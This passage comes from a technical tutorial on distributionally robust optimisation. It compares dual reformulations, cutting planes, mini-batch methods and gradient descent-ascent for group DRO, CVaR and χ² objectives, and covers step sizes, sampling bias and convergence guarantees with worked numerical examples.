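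Bias can also come from the way we write a dual. The KL-penalised loss, λ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)], has a logarithm outside the average. With a batch of one, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so training would minimise the ordinary average loss. For the three losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 with λ = 0.5, the estimate averages 0.6 instead of the correct 0.742. The equivalent form with a shift τ is an average of single-point terms, so training τ alongside x removes the bias and needs no ascent.

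### Multipliers close to zero

A dual's gradients can be unbiased but too variable to use. For a φ-divergence ball, the dual contains the terms λφ\*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), which divide by the multiplier λ, so when λ is small, a slight error in the threshold η has a large effect on the gradient.

For the χ² ball, the dual's gradients are very sensitive to η when λ is small. The dual multiplies the gradient of a sampled point by (1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/λ)₊. For the three losses with λ = 1 and the matching threshold η = 0.6, these multiples are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. With λ = 0.01, the matching threshold is 1.08 and the multiples are 0, 0 and 3. But if η is 0.1 too low, the third multiple rises to 13, and if η is 0.1 too high, all three are zero and x receives no gradient. The slope in λ is even more sensitive to η because it contains (ℓᵢ − η)²/(2λ²), which is 72 for the third point when λ = 0.01 and η = 0.98.

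Successful robust training tends to make the multiplier λ small, because it evens out the losses. As long as no worst-case weight reaches zero, the best λ for a χ² ball is √(V/(2ρ)), where V is the variance of the losses. If V falls from 0.14 to 0.0014, λ falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the same error in η matters ten times as much.

Namkoong and Duchi found that stochastic gradient descent generally fails on this dual, even when they kept λ above a positive bound that shrank during training. They left the simulations out of the paper as "a bit boring", so readers cannot tell how wide a range of problems and settings they tested. Still, the algebra above gives good reason to expect difficulties with this method.

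Their alternative keeps the weights q and searches for the saddle point. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw one data point i, with probability qᵢ.
2. Estimate the list of losses by putting ℓᵢ/qᵢ in position i and zeros elsewhere.
3. Take an ascent step on q with this estimate, and project the result back into the uncertainty set.
4. Take a descent step on x with the gradient of ℓᵢ.

The descent step needs no weight because the sampling already favours points with large qᵢ. The estimate in the second step is also unbiased. For example, with q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the estimate is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1.67, 0) or (0, 0, 2.2), depending on which point is sampled, and its average is (0.2, 0.5, 1.1).

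This method can also involve dividing by a small number, since ℓᵢ/qᵢ becomes large when qᵢ is small. For the χ² divergence, Namkoong and Duchi limit this ratio by keeping every weight above a small floor. Projecting n weights normally takes time proportional to n, but they store the weights in a balanced search tree, which reduces the time to the order of log n. Their method needs on the order of (R²L² + ρ)/ε² iterations to come within ε of the optimum, about as many as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Here R bounds the size of x and L bounds the slope of the losses.

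That comparison depends on their choice of radius, ρ/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. For a fixed radius ρ, Levy and colleagues restate the complexity as (1 + ρN)/ε² for N data points. By this measure the method is optimal when ρ is at most about 1/N, but its guarantee is worse than that of full-batch training when ρ is about 1 or more. The theory also assumes convex losses.

A simpler option for many users is to replace the fixed-radius ball with a penalty. λ is then a constant that the modeller chooses, so it cannot drift towards zero. Levy and colleagues point out that practitioners usually don't know the right radius in advance and can tune λ on validation data instead. If the radius must be fixed, they propose dividing the plausible range of λ into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower, training once on each interval, and keeping the best result. This takes seven runs for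 an accuracy of 1% of the largest possible loss.

### Problems that fit a solver

If the loss is convex and the problem is moderately sized, the usual choice is to solve the dual reformulation with a convex solver. This avoids mini-batch noise and gives a bound on the distance from the global optimum, which descent-ascent does not provide by itself. Integer decisions affect this choice, as Tian and Zeng found when they compared dual reformulations with cutting planes.

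Their algorithm keeps a finite pool of scenarios. A master problem finds the best x that is robust to every permitted distribution on those scenarios. A subproblem then holds x fixed and searches the full uncertainty set for a distribution that violates a constraint. If the search finds one, the algorithm adds its scenarios to the pool and solves the master problem again. If no such distribution exists, x is optimal. The two best versions split the search into a linear programme for the probabilities and a separate problem that looks for one new scenario at a time.

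They tested the methods on knapsack problems, in which the aim is to select the most valuable items within fixed capacity limits when the amount of capacity that each item uses is uncertain. They allowed one hour for each run. The results were:

| Type of constraint | Instances | Solved by dual reformulation | Solved by best cutting-plane versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in worst-case expectation | 160 | 48.1% | 100% |
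| Holds with probability one under every permitted distribution | 160 | 35.6% | 100% |
| Holds with at least a set probability | 180 | 20.6% | 100% |

The tests include second-moment sets, for which no dual reformulation was available, so the percentages mix cases where the dual was slow with cases where there was no dual to solve. The timings for worst-case expectations are more informative. With 600 continuous variables, 300 constraints and bounds on first moments, the dual took between 4.5 and 17 seconds, and the faster of the two best cutting-plane versions took between 7 and 24 seconds. When the variables had to be integers, the dual ran out of time in every configuration, with optimality gaps of 0.1% to 1.5%. The two cutting-plane versions finished in 71 to 455 seconds.

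The results for Wasserstein balls were similar. With 300 data samples and continuous variables, the dual took 101 seconds, while the two cutting-plane versions took 243 and 983. With integer variables, the dual again timed out, while the cutting-plane versions took 55 and 275 seconds. These results give little reason to abandon an existing convex dual, but good reason to try cutting planes for integer decisions. Tian and Zeng did not test descent-ascent, which cannot take gradient steps on integers. Cutting planes are not easy to apply to neural networks, because the master problem has to be solved to global optimality.

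### When the worst case is part of the answer

An engineer may want to see the scenario that a design is protected against, and a model developer may want to know which groups of data the model performs worst on. This need is only sometimes a reason to use descent-ascent, because for divergence sets the dual formula gives the worst-case weights directly, without a separate variable for them.

The case for descent-ascent is stronger for sets defined by moments or transport costs, where a dual solution leaves the worst-case distribution implicit in the multipliers. Tian and Zeng give a two-variable example in which their method shows this distribution. When they bounded only the means, it put much of its probability on a few points. When they also required certain shares of the probability to lie near the mean, it spread over more points, and the minimised cost fell from −66.12 to −68.29. A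 modeller who can see the first distribution may judge it implausible and tighten the set, a judgement that is hard to make from the multipliers alone.

Descent-ascent also produces an explicit y, such as a set of perturbed images or a list of group weights. Because y lags behind x, its last value from training may not be the worst case for the final model. Solving the inner problem again with x fixed gives a y that is safer to report.

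### Where the dual works well

The two main objections to the dual don't apply to CVaR or penalised objectives, because the dual is an average over data points and no multiplier appears in a denominator. Levy and colleagues tested stochastic gradient descent on these duals in a digit-recognition task with 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. With small uncertainty sets, it performed as well as their proposed method. The step size for η had little effect on the result, so the extra parameter added little tuning.

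The dual method struggled with large uncertainty sets, falling further behind as α decreased from 0.02 to 0.0002. This happened because its formula multiplies the gradient of any loss above the threshold by 1/α. At α = 0.02, about one point in 50 contributes a gradient, which is multiplied by 50. At α = 0.0002, only about one in 5,000 contributes, and the multiplier is 5,000. Most batches then contain no useful information about x, and a few produce very large steps.

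### Solving the inner problem on each batch

Another approach is to solve the inner problem exactly at every step, as in full-batch training, but only over a random batch of n data points. Levy and colleagues update x with the worst-case weights within that batch. The method has no ascent variable or multiplier to train. For CVaR, this means training on the highest losses in each batch.

Using the worst case within each batch introduces a bias, because it is milder on average than the worst case over all the data. For the three losses with α = 2/3, the full CVaR is 0.8. A batch of one leaves no choice of weights, so the expected value is the ordinary average, 0.6. With two random draws, the cap on each weight is ¾, and the expected worst case is 0.7. The bias is downward because the batch limits which points can receive weight. In the two-group example it was upward, because noise in the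 estimated group means raised the expected maximum.

Levy and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order 1/√(αn) for CVaR and 1/(λn) for the χ² penalty. Here αn is effectively the number of points in the batch whose losses CVaR averages. With α = 0.02 and a batch of 50, αn is 1, so the batch CVaR is the largest loss in the batch.

For convex losses, they compare the number of gradient evaluations that each method needs to come within ε of the optimum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

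| Method | CVaR at level α | χ² ball of radius ρ | χ² penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch subgradient | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Stochastic gradients on the dual | 1/(α²ε²) | none | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Stochastic descent-ascent | N/ε² | ρN/ε² | none |
| Their best batch-based method | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower bound for any method of this kind | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

"None" means they list no guarantee. The main theoretical advantage of their method over descent-ascent is that its guarantees do not depend on the size of the dataset. For CVaR and the χ² penalty, these guarantees also match the lower bound, so no method that samples data in this way can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

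Levy and colleagues use a multilevel estimator to obtain the rates in the fourth row in general. It usually draws a small batch, occasionally draws a large one, and scales up the corrections from the large batches so that the estimate is correct on average. Plain mini-batches reach the same rates for CVaR and the χ² penalty only under extra conditions, such as smooth losses. In their experiments, the multilevel estimator was slower than plain mini-batches because its gradients varied more.

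The experiments trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. Mini-batch training needed 9 to 16 times fewer passes through the data than full-batch training to come within 2% of the best training objective on the digits, and 27 to 36 times fewer on ImageNet (about 1.2 million training images). For the χ² penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes, while the full-batch method took 380. Batches of 10 needed only 7 passes but took 850 minutes, partly because they used parallel hardware poorly.

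The bias mattered less in the experiments than the theory allows. In most of them it had little effect on the final objective for batches larger than 10, though on the digits with a χ² ball even batches of 50 never came within 2% of the optimum. Levy and colleagues also measured the bias directly and found that it was large for small batches. They suggest that it may be nearly constant in x, which would shift the objective without moving the minimiser much.

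This method is also easy to apply to neural networks. The bounds on bias and variance do not assume convexity, although the guarantees in the table do. The method suits group DRO less well, because the batch would need enough examples from every group to estimate each mean.

### Measured comparisons

Levy and colleagues also compared descent-ascent with their mini-batch method, for both CVaR and the χ² ball. On the digits, descent-ascent was faster, and much faster for the χ² ball. The mini-batch method was significantly faster on ImageNet.

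They explain the reversal by the number of points that the model still gets wrong. The factor N in the guarantee for descent-ascent is an upper bound that counts every point as if it had a large loss. On the digits, the classifier soon misclassified fewer than 100 of the 60,600 training images, so the effective number was small. On ImageNet, it misclassified more than 100,000. They also describe a thought experiment in which every data point appears m times. The copies do not affect the mini-batch method, but they should slow descent-ascent by a factor of m, because it has to learn a separate weight for each copy.

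Descent-ascent was much harder to tune. Across the four combinations of dataset and objective, the best step size for x was always 0.02 or 0.05, while the best step size for q ranged from 0.003 down to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A common way to tune a step size is to reduce it until training stops diverging. This failed for q because a step size that was too large typically made training converge to a suboptimal point, with no visible sign of a problem.

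A more elaborate form of descent-ascent does better on convex problems. *DRAGO* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2024) combines descent on x and ascent on q, using stored losses and gradients from earlier iterations to reduce the noise in each new estimate. It adds penalties on x and q that make the objective strongly convex in x and strongly concave in q. Under these conditions, the paper proves linear convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The mini-batch method of Levy and colleagues has no such guarantee because its bias does not vanish at a fixed batch size.

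In one test, Mehta and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 270 parameters to recognise emotions in 8,000 short texts, using a penalised CVaR objective. Within 4 seconds, their method reduced the distance from the optimum to about 10⁻⁵ of its starting value. The mini-batch method, with batches of 64, was still 100 to 1,000 times further away, as was LSVRG, another method that reduces gradient noise. A planner who needs an accurate optimum has more to gain from this precision than someone training a classifier. Levy and colleagues' digit classifiers reached their best test performance well before the training objective converged. For CVaR, the best performance took fewer than 50 passes, while convergence took more than 115.

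Mehta and colleagues did not include stochastic gradients on the dual among their baselines, and they left nonconvex losses to future work. Levy and colleagues also used linear models in their experiments. Sagawa and colleagues trained deep networks, but they ruled out the dual by argument without running it. So none of these papers compares a dual with descent-ascent on a nonconvex model. For neural networks, the choice has to rest on the arguments about bias and stability, which do not depend on convexity, and on the assumption that the results for linear models carry over.

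### Choosing a method

The recommendations below follow from these arguments and tests. Where two methods are listed, the first is simpler to set up.

| Problem | Recommended method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, continuous decisions, moderate size | Dual reformulation in a convex solver | Fast, with a bound on the distance from the optimum |
| Integer decisions, or moment sets without a compact dual | Cutting planes | The dual is slow or unavailable |
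| CVaR with moderate α, any model | Stochastic gradients on the dual, or an exact solution on each batch | Unbiased dual with one extra parameter |
| CVaR with very small α | Exact solution on each batch, with n several times 1/α | Dual gradients are rare and very large |
| KL or χ² penalty, any model | Stochastic gradients on the dual, or an exact solution on each batch | λ is fixed, so it cannot approach zero |
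| Divergence ball whose radius is negotiable | Replace the ball by a penalty and tune λ | Avoids the unstable multiplier |
| χ² ball with a fixed radius | Exact solution on large batches; descent-ascent if the loss is convex and the radius is very small | Stochastic gradients on the dual are unstable |
| Group DRO | Descent-ascent | Mini-batches give biased gradients of the largest group mean |
| Wasserstein ball, smooth nonconvex loss | Fix λ and run ascent on each data point | With a large λ, each point has a single maximum |
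| Input perturbations of a deep network | Descent-ascent, usually with several ascent steps per descent step | No exact dual in general |
| Penalised convex problem that needs high accuracy | Descent-ascent with noise reduction | Linear convergence without a batch bias |

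## Running gradient descent-ascent

Gradient descent-ascent needs starting values for x and y, a step size for each, and an operation P that returns y to the uncertainty set after a step. In its basic form, the algorithm is:

```
choose x₀, y₀ in Y, step sizes ηx and ηy, and a number of steps T
for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:
    gx = gradient of f in x at (xₜ, yₜ), exact or estimated
    gy = gradient of f in y at (xₜ, yₜ), exact or estimated
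    xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηx·gx
    yₜ₊₁ = P(yₜ + ηy·gy)
return one of the xₜ, or their average
```

In group DRO, y is the vector q of group weights, which usually starts with equal entries. gx is the weighted sum of the groups' gradients, and gy is the list of group losses. Computing gx and gy exactly requires a pass through the whole dataset, so training normally uses mini-batch estimates.

### Update order

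The version above is simultaneous because it computes both gradients before updating either variable. An alternating version updates x first and then computes gy at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ).

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved that alternating updates converge faster than simultaneous ones when f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Ignoring constants and logarithms, simultaneous updates need κx + κy + κxy² iterations, and alternating updates need at most κx + κy + κxy(√κx + √κy). Here κx and κy are the condition numbers in each variable, and κxy measures how strongly the variables interact. If all three are 100, these expressions equal 10,200 and 2,200.

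*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for alternating updates when f is linear in each variable and both variables are weight vectors. If some saddle point gives every entry a positive weight, the error of the averaged alternating iterates shrinks like 1/T, compared with the known rate of 1/√T for simultaneous updates.

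Neither result covers neural networks. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (Boţ and Böhm, 2022) proved that, for nonconvex-concave problems, alternating updates converge at a rate of the same order as Lin and colleagues had shown for simultaneous updates. With no proven difference in speed, the choice between them can depend on how much computation each iteration takes.

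For reweighting with full gradients, alternating the updates adds no computation, because the ascent step uses the losses at xₜ₊₁, which the next descent step needs anyway. For input perturbations, one backward pass through the network gives both gradients at the same (x,y), so simultaneous updates take one pass per iteration, while alternating updates take two.

Sagawa and colleagues need only one pass because they update q first and use the same batch for both steps. The group weights then depend on the batch, and this dependence grows with the ascent step size. In the earlier example, group A's loss is always 0.4 and group B's is 0 or 1. If the groups start with equal weights and the exponentiated-gradient step size is 0.01, B's weight becomes 0.499 after a loss of 0 and 0.5015 after a loss of 1, a negligible difference. With a step size of 1, it becomes 0.40 or 0.65, so B's high-loss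 examples count for too much.

### Number of ascent steps

The algorithm can take several ascent steps before each descent step, to bring y closer to the maximiser. For group weights, repeating the ascent on one batch achieves little, because the losses do not change while x is fixed. Five exponentiated-gradient steps of size 0.01 give exactly the same weights as one step of size 0.05. Using a fresh batch for each ascent step would average out noise. Each batch needs a forward pass to compute the losses, but no backward pass.

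Input perturbations are different because the gradient changes as y moves, so each ascent step adds information, but it also requires a full forward and backward pass. With K ascent steps per descent step, an iteration takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. The extra steps are often worthwhile because perturbations usually start from scratch with each new batch of images. Group weights carry over between batches, so one ascent step per descent step can be enough.

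Methods that nearly solve the inner problem at each iteration have the best proven complexity for nonconvex-concave problems. Boţ and Böhm note that these methods are usually quite complicated and are mostly not used in deep learning.

### Projection or exponentiated gradient

When y is a weight vector, two ascent steps are common. Projected gradient adds ηy times the losses to the weights and projects the result onto the simplex. Exponentiated gradient multiplies each weight by exp(ηyℓᵢ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1, so it needs no separate projection.

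This example uses the losses 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 again, with equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.221, 1.649 and 3.004, which sum to 5.874. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.208, 0.281 and 0.511, which raise the objective from 0.6 to 0.744. Projected gradient first gives (0.533, 0.833, 1.433), which is then projected to (0, 0.2, 0.8), with an objective of 0.98.

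Near equal weights, an exponentiated-gradient step over m groups moves q about 1/m as far as a projected-gradient step of the same size, so the two step sizes are not comparable. With a step size of ⅓, projected gradient gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), close to the exponentiated-gradient result for a step size of 1.

Each method chooses the new weights by maximising the weighted loss minus a penalty for moving away from the current weights qₜ. The penalty is ‖q − qₜ‖²/(2ηy) for projected gradient and 1/ηy times the KL divergence from qₜ for exponentiated gradient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) write the step in this form in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*. With the KL divergence, the derivation used earlier for the KL penalty gives qᵢ proportional to qₜ,ᵢ exp(ηyℓᵢ), which is the exponentiated-gradient update.

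If the current weights are equal, one step therefore exactly solves the KL-penalised inner problem from the section on duality, with penalty λ = 1/ηy. In the example, the weighted loss is 0.744 and the KL divergence is 0.072, so the penalised value is 0.672. The closed formula also gives log(5.874/3) = 0.672.

If the losses stay fixed, t steps give weights proportional to exp(tηyℓᵢ), which is the exact solution for a penalty of 1/(tηy). Two steps of size 1 give (0.113, 0.205, 0.682), the weights found earlier for λ = 0.5. After ten steps the third weight is 0.997, and in the limit all the weight is on the largest loss. The penalty in each step therefore slows q but does not change its limit.

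Exponentiated gradient has the better theoretical guarantee when there are many weights. For n weights on the simplex, *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives an error after t steps of order √(log n / t) for exponentiated gradient and √(n / t) for projected gradient, when each entry of the gradient is bounded. These rates are stated for convex minimisation, which is equivalent to concave maximisation. The numerators, √(log n) and √n, are 1.2 and 2 for four groups, but 3.7 and 1,000 for a million data points. However, Nan and colleagues report that projected alternating updates often do better in practice on games.

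Exponentiated gradient can also be slow to react when the worst group changes. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is ηy times the sum of all past differences between the corresponding losses. If the third loss exceeds the second by 0.6 for 1,000 steps and the two then swap, their weights take another 1,000 steps to become equal. Projected gradient with a step size of ⅓ takes five steps, no matter how long the third point held all the weight.

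The weights can also underflow. With a step size of 1 and the same gap of 0.6, the smaller weight rounds to zero in single precision after about 175 steps, and multiplicative updates cannot raise it again. Storing the logarithms of the weights prevents this.

A cap on the weights requires one more operation, a projection onto the permitted weights. If no weight may exceed one half, the third weight of 0.511 is too large. The projection finds the permitted weights nearest in KL divergence by lowering the third weight to 0.5 and scaling up the other two to 0.213 and 0.287. For m groups, this takes time of order m log m, according to *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022).

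### A penalty on the weights

The group DRO objective is linear in q, so when groups tie for the largest loss there are many maximisers. Subtracting a small strongly convex penalty makes the objective strongly concave in q, so that only one maximiser remains. With u for the equal weights, the penalised worst-case loss is

Φμ(x) = max over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ(x) − (μ/2)‖q − u‖².

The penalty is never negative, so Φμ is at most Φ. It is largest when one group has all the weight, where ‖q − u‖² = (1 − 1/m)² + (m − 1)/m² = 1 − 1/m. Choosing the worst group's corner of the simplex in the maximisation therefore gives

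Φ(x) − (μ/2)(1 − 1/m) ≤ Φμ(x) ≤ Φ(x).

The parameters minimising Φμ therefore have a worst-case loss within (μ/2)(1 − 1/m) of the lowest possible. To keep this gap below 0.01 with four groups, μ can be up to about 0.027.

The maximiser is the projection of u + ℓ/μ onto the simplex, where ℓ is the list of losses. With the three losses and μ = 1, it is (0, 0.2, 0.8) and Φμ is 0.807, compared with Φ = 1.1. If the largest loss exceeds the next largest by at least μ, its group still receives all the weight. The penalty then only subtracts a constant, so the gradient is unchanged. With μ = 0.1, the penalty therefore affects training only when the leading losses are within 0.1 of each other. If the losses are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the unique maximiser is (0, ½, ½), and Φμ does not have the kink that Φ has there. A smaller μ reduces the error but raises the condition number κ, which slows the guaranteed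 convergence.

To use the penalty, subtract μ(qᵢ − 1/m) from each entry of gy. This changes nothing in the descent step.

A KL penalty λ Σ qᵢ log(mqᵢ) also gives a unique maximiser, and it lowers Φ by at most λ log m. Its slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so it does not meet the smoothness condition behind κ. However, it combines naturally with exponentiated gradient, where the update makes the new qᵢ proportional to qᵢ^(1 − ηyλ) exp(ηyℓᵢ). If ηyλ is between 0 and 1, the exponent 1 − ηyλ gradually discounts old losses, which solves the problem of slow recovery. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a KL penalty to keep the weights from collapsing onto one hard group, and *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses one to limit reweighting in speech models.

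A moving average can discount old losses too. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, set each group's weight from the exponential of its recent average loss, instead of accumulating losses over the whole run. They also clip the averages and cap the weights. In a small test on mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a group DRO baseline and 39.6% with their method. The baseline concentrated its weights on about 12 groups, while their method spread them over about 24.

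### Sampling without bias

For group DRO, the sampling scheme must give unbiased estimates of both the weighted gradient and the list of group losses. The table shows three ways to do this with m groups. The last column gives the number of examples needed to come within ε of the optimum for convex losses, ignoring constants.

| Examples drawn | Estimate of gx | Estimate of gy | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
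| One from every group | Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ | (ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ) | m log m / ε² |
| One, from a group chosen uniformly | m·qᵢ∇ℓᵢ | m·ℓᵢ in position i, zeros elsewhere | m² log m / ε² |
| One, from group i with probability qᵢ | ∇ℓᵢ | ℓᵢ/qᵢ in position i, zeros elsewhere | m log m / ε², with the change below |

Sagawa and colleagues analysed uniform sampling. For the three losses, it gives (0.6, 0, 0), (0, 1.5, 0) or (0, 0, 3.3) with equal probability, and these average to (0.2, 0.5, 1.1). The factor m makes the estimates correct on average but also makes them large, and Zhang and colleagues identify their size as the reason for the extra factor of m in the guarantee.

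Soma and colleagues proposed drawing the group from q. Zhang and colleagues point out that Soma's proof compares the result with weights chosen independently of the run, whereas the worst-case weights depend on the run. They fix this with a slightly biased estimate. For losses between 0 and 1, they replace the ascent on ℓᵢ/qᵢ with a descent on (1 − ℓᵢ)/(qᵢ + γ), where the small constant γ keeps the estimate from becoming huge when qᵢ is tiny.

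Reusing examples can introduce bias too. An earlier method drew one example from each group and used their losses in the ascent step for m iterations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the examples influence q, which then influences x, so from the third iteration their losses are biased estimates of the group losses.

A more common error is to draw an ordinary random batch and count absent groups as having zero loss. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* does this, and notes that the weights of absent groups decay. In the waterbird data, a random batch of 128 would contain no waterbird on land about 22% of the time. If that group's average loss is 1.0, the ascent step uses 0.78 on average. A common group with a loss of 0.8 would then gain weight relative to waterbirds on land, despite having a lower loss. Drawing equal numbers from every group corrects this, as does dividing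 each group's batch loss by the probability that the group appears in a batch.

### Which parameters to return

For convex losses, the usual guarantee applies to the average of all the xₜ, because averaging smooths out oscillation around the saddle point. For nonconvex losses, an average can be worse than every point in it. If Φ(x) = (x² − 1)², both x = 1 and x = −1 have a loss of 0, but their average, x = 0, has a loss of 1.

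Lin and colleagues return one of the iterates at random. Their analysis bounds the average size, over the run, of the gradient of Φ or of a smoothed version of Φ, so a random iterate satisfies that bound in expectation. They give no comparable bound for the last iterate, which may be a poor one if the iterates oscillate.

In practice, it is better to evaluate several saved models and keep the best. This takes little compute for group DRO, where each model can be scored by its largest group loss on validation data. The current training objective can't replace this check because the group weights q may lag behind changes in the group losses. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

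This choice needs enough validation examples from the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their waterbird validation set and warned that a skewed set would make tuning noisier. A validation set with the same proportions as the training set and a quarter of its size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so one more error among them would lower the group's accuracy by 7 percentage points. The final evaluation should use separate test data, since the best of many noisy validation scores is likely to overstate performance.

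### Cost and new hyperparameters

With group weights, each iteration takes almost the same time and memory as ordinary training on the same batch, because the algorithm only has to store and update m extra numbers. Sampling can take longer if every batch must contain all the groups. With one weight per data point, updating the whole weight vector may also add noticeable time.

The main new hyperparameter is the ascent step size, ηy. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it for group DRO, which leaves ηy to set separately. A rough calculation helps to choose a starting value. With exponentiated gradient, ηy = 0.01 and a loss difference of 0.6 between two groups, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 167 steps, or between four and five passes through the waterbird data with batches of 128. If training lasts only one pass,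 this step size will leave the weights nearly equal. Soma and colleagues report that decreasing step sizes stabilise training and often work better than fixed ones.

A penalty adds a parameter to choose, μ or λ, and input perturbations add the number of ascent steps. To choose the strength of a penalty, the modeller trains one model for each candidate value and compares their worst-group validation results. Penalised training losses cannot be used for this comparison, because changing the strength changes the objective. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) identifies this repeated training as a drawback of group DRO when a parameter controls how far the weights may move from uniform.

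## Convergence guarantees and step sizes for nonconvex-concave problems

Convergence theorems give step sizes for gradient descent-ascent and bound the number of gradient evaluations, though tuning can also find workable step sizes. The theorems guarantee a stationary point of the worst-case loss Φ, where Φ is nearly flat, but this point may not be a minimum. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general.

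Lin and colleagues' theorems require concavity in y, so they do not cover input perturbations of a deep network, whose loss is not concave in y. The paper cites a proof that, without concavity, even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.

### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

Φ is differentiable with a 2κℓ-Lipschitz gradient if f is ℓ-smooth and strongly concave in y. A point x is then ε-stationary if ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε.

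Under concavity alone, Φ can have kinks, so a small gradient is no longer a sensible target. In the earlier example Φ(x) = |x|, for any ε below 1, only x = 0 would pass the test, so even x = 0.000001 would fail.

The usual remedy is to measure the gradient of a smoothed version of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

Φₑ(x) = min over w of Φ(w) + ℓ‖w − x‖².

The envelope at x is the minimum over w of the worst-case loss at w plus the penalty ℓ‖w − x‖². If x̂ is the minimising w, the gradient of the envelope at x is 2ℓ(x − x̂). For example, if the worst-case loss is |x| and ℓ = 1, the envelope is x² when x is between −½ and ½, and |x| − ¼ elsewhere. At x = 0.03 its gradient is 0.06, which is below 0.1, so this point is 0.1-stationary.

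In general, an ε-stationary x lies within ε/(2ℓ) of a point x̂ where Φ has a subgradient of length at most ε. The subgradient bound applies at x̂ and not necessarily at x, but the two points are very close when ε is small.

The envelope is well behaved because Φ is weakly convex, meaning it becomes convex when we add a multiple of ‖x‖². For each fixed y, f + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex in x, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. So Φ can have kinks like that of |x| but not like that of −|x|.

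### Stationarity of f

Many papers use a different target, a pair (x,y) at which a small step in x alone barely decreases f and a small step in y alone barely increases it. The pair is ε-stationary for f if ‖∇ₓf(x,y)‖ ≤ ε and an ascent step of size 1/ℓ, followed by projection onto Y, moves y by at most ε/ℓ. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, call this game stationarity and the condition on Φ optimisation stationarity. They warn that comparisons between algorithms often confuse the two.

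For a robust learner, stationarity of f can be much too weak. Suppose two groups have losses 0.5 + 0.1x and 0.5 − 0.1x, and let y be the difference between their weights. Then f = 0.5 + 0.1xy, with y between −1 and 1. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, the gradients of the two groups cancel, so the x-gradient is zero. The y-gradient is only 0.01. With ℓ = 1, the pair is 0.01-stationary for f. But Φ(x) = 0.5 + 0.1|x| has a slope of 0.1 at this point, and so does its envelope. (This objective alone would allow a smaller ℓ, but ℓ = 1 is right if the losses also depend on other parameters with curvature 1.)

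Lin and colleagues prove how to convert each condition into the other. In the concave case, to make x stationary for Φ to within about 4ε, the pair must be stationary for f to within ε²/max{1, ℓD}, where D is the diameter of Y. With strong concavity, a tolerance of ε/(2κ) for f gives 2ε for Φ. Going from Φ to f is easier, and takes on the order of ε⁻² extra gradient evaluations in the concave case and κ log(1/ε) in the strongly concave case. A fast rate for f therefore implies little about the worst-case loss until it is converted to a rate for Φ.

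### Guarantees for smooth objectives

Lin and colleagues analyse simultaneous updates, with one descent step and one projected ascent step per iteration. Δ denotes Φ(x₀) − min Φ, the most that training could lower the worst-case loss.

If f is ℓ-smooth and strongly concave in y, and Y is convex and bounded, they set

ηy = 1/ℓ and ηx = 1/(16(κ+1)²ℓ).

The number of gradient evaluations needed for ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε is then of order (κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²)/ε². With stochastic gradients of variance σ², the step sizes stay the same, but each gradient is averaged over max{1, 48κσ²/ε²} examples, and the total rises to order κ³ε⁻⁴. For κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each step would use a batch of 48,000 examples. The same method of proof also works for single examples, but the bound becomes κ³ε⁻⁵.

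If f is only concave in y, they also assume that it changes at a rate of at most L in x. The step sizes are

ηy = 1/ℓ and ηx = min{ε²/(80ℓL²), ε⁴/(4096ℓ³L²D²)},

and the cost is of order ε⁻⁶. The stochastic version works with single examples, but it needs an ascent step of order ε² and a descent step of order ε⁶. Its cost is of order ε⁻⁸.

Halving ε multiplies these costs by 4 and 16 in the strongly concave case, and by 64 and 256 in the concave case.

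Lin and colleagues prove that the algorithm visits a stationary x at some point in the run, though they note that y may still change a great deal when x is close to stationary. Their theorems are therefore consistent with the known examples in which descent-ascent circles a saddle point without reaching it.

### Why one ascent step per iteration is enough

With strong concavity, the proof follows δₜ = ‖y\*(xₜ) − yₜ‖², the squared distance between the maximiser and the current y. An ascent step shrinks this distance, while a descent step moves the maximiser by at most κ times the change in x. Together they give

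δₜ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³ℓ²ηx²) δₜ₋₁ + 4κ³ηx²‖∇Φ(xₜ₋₁)‖².

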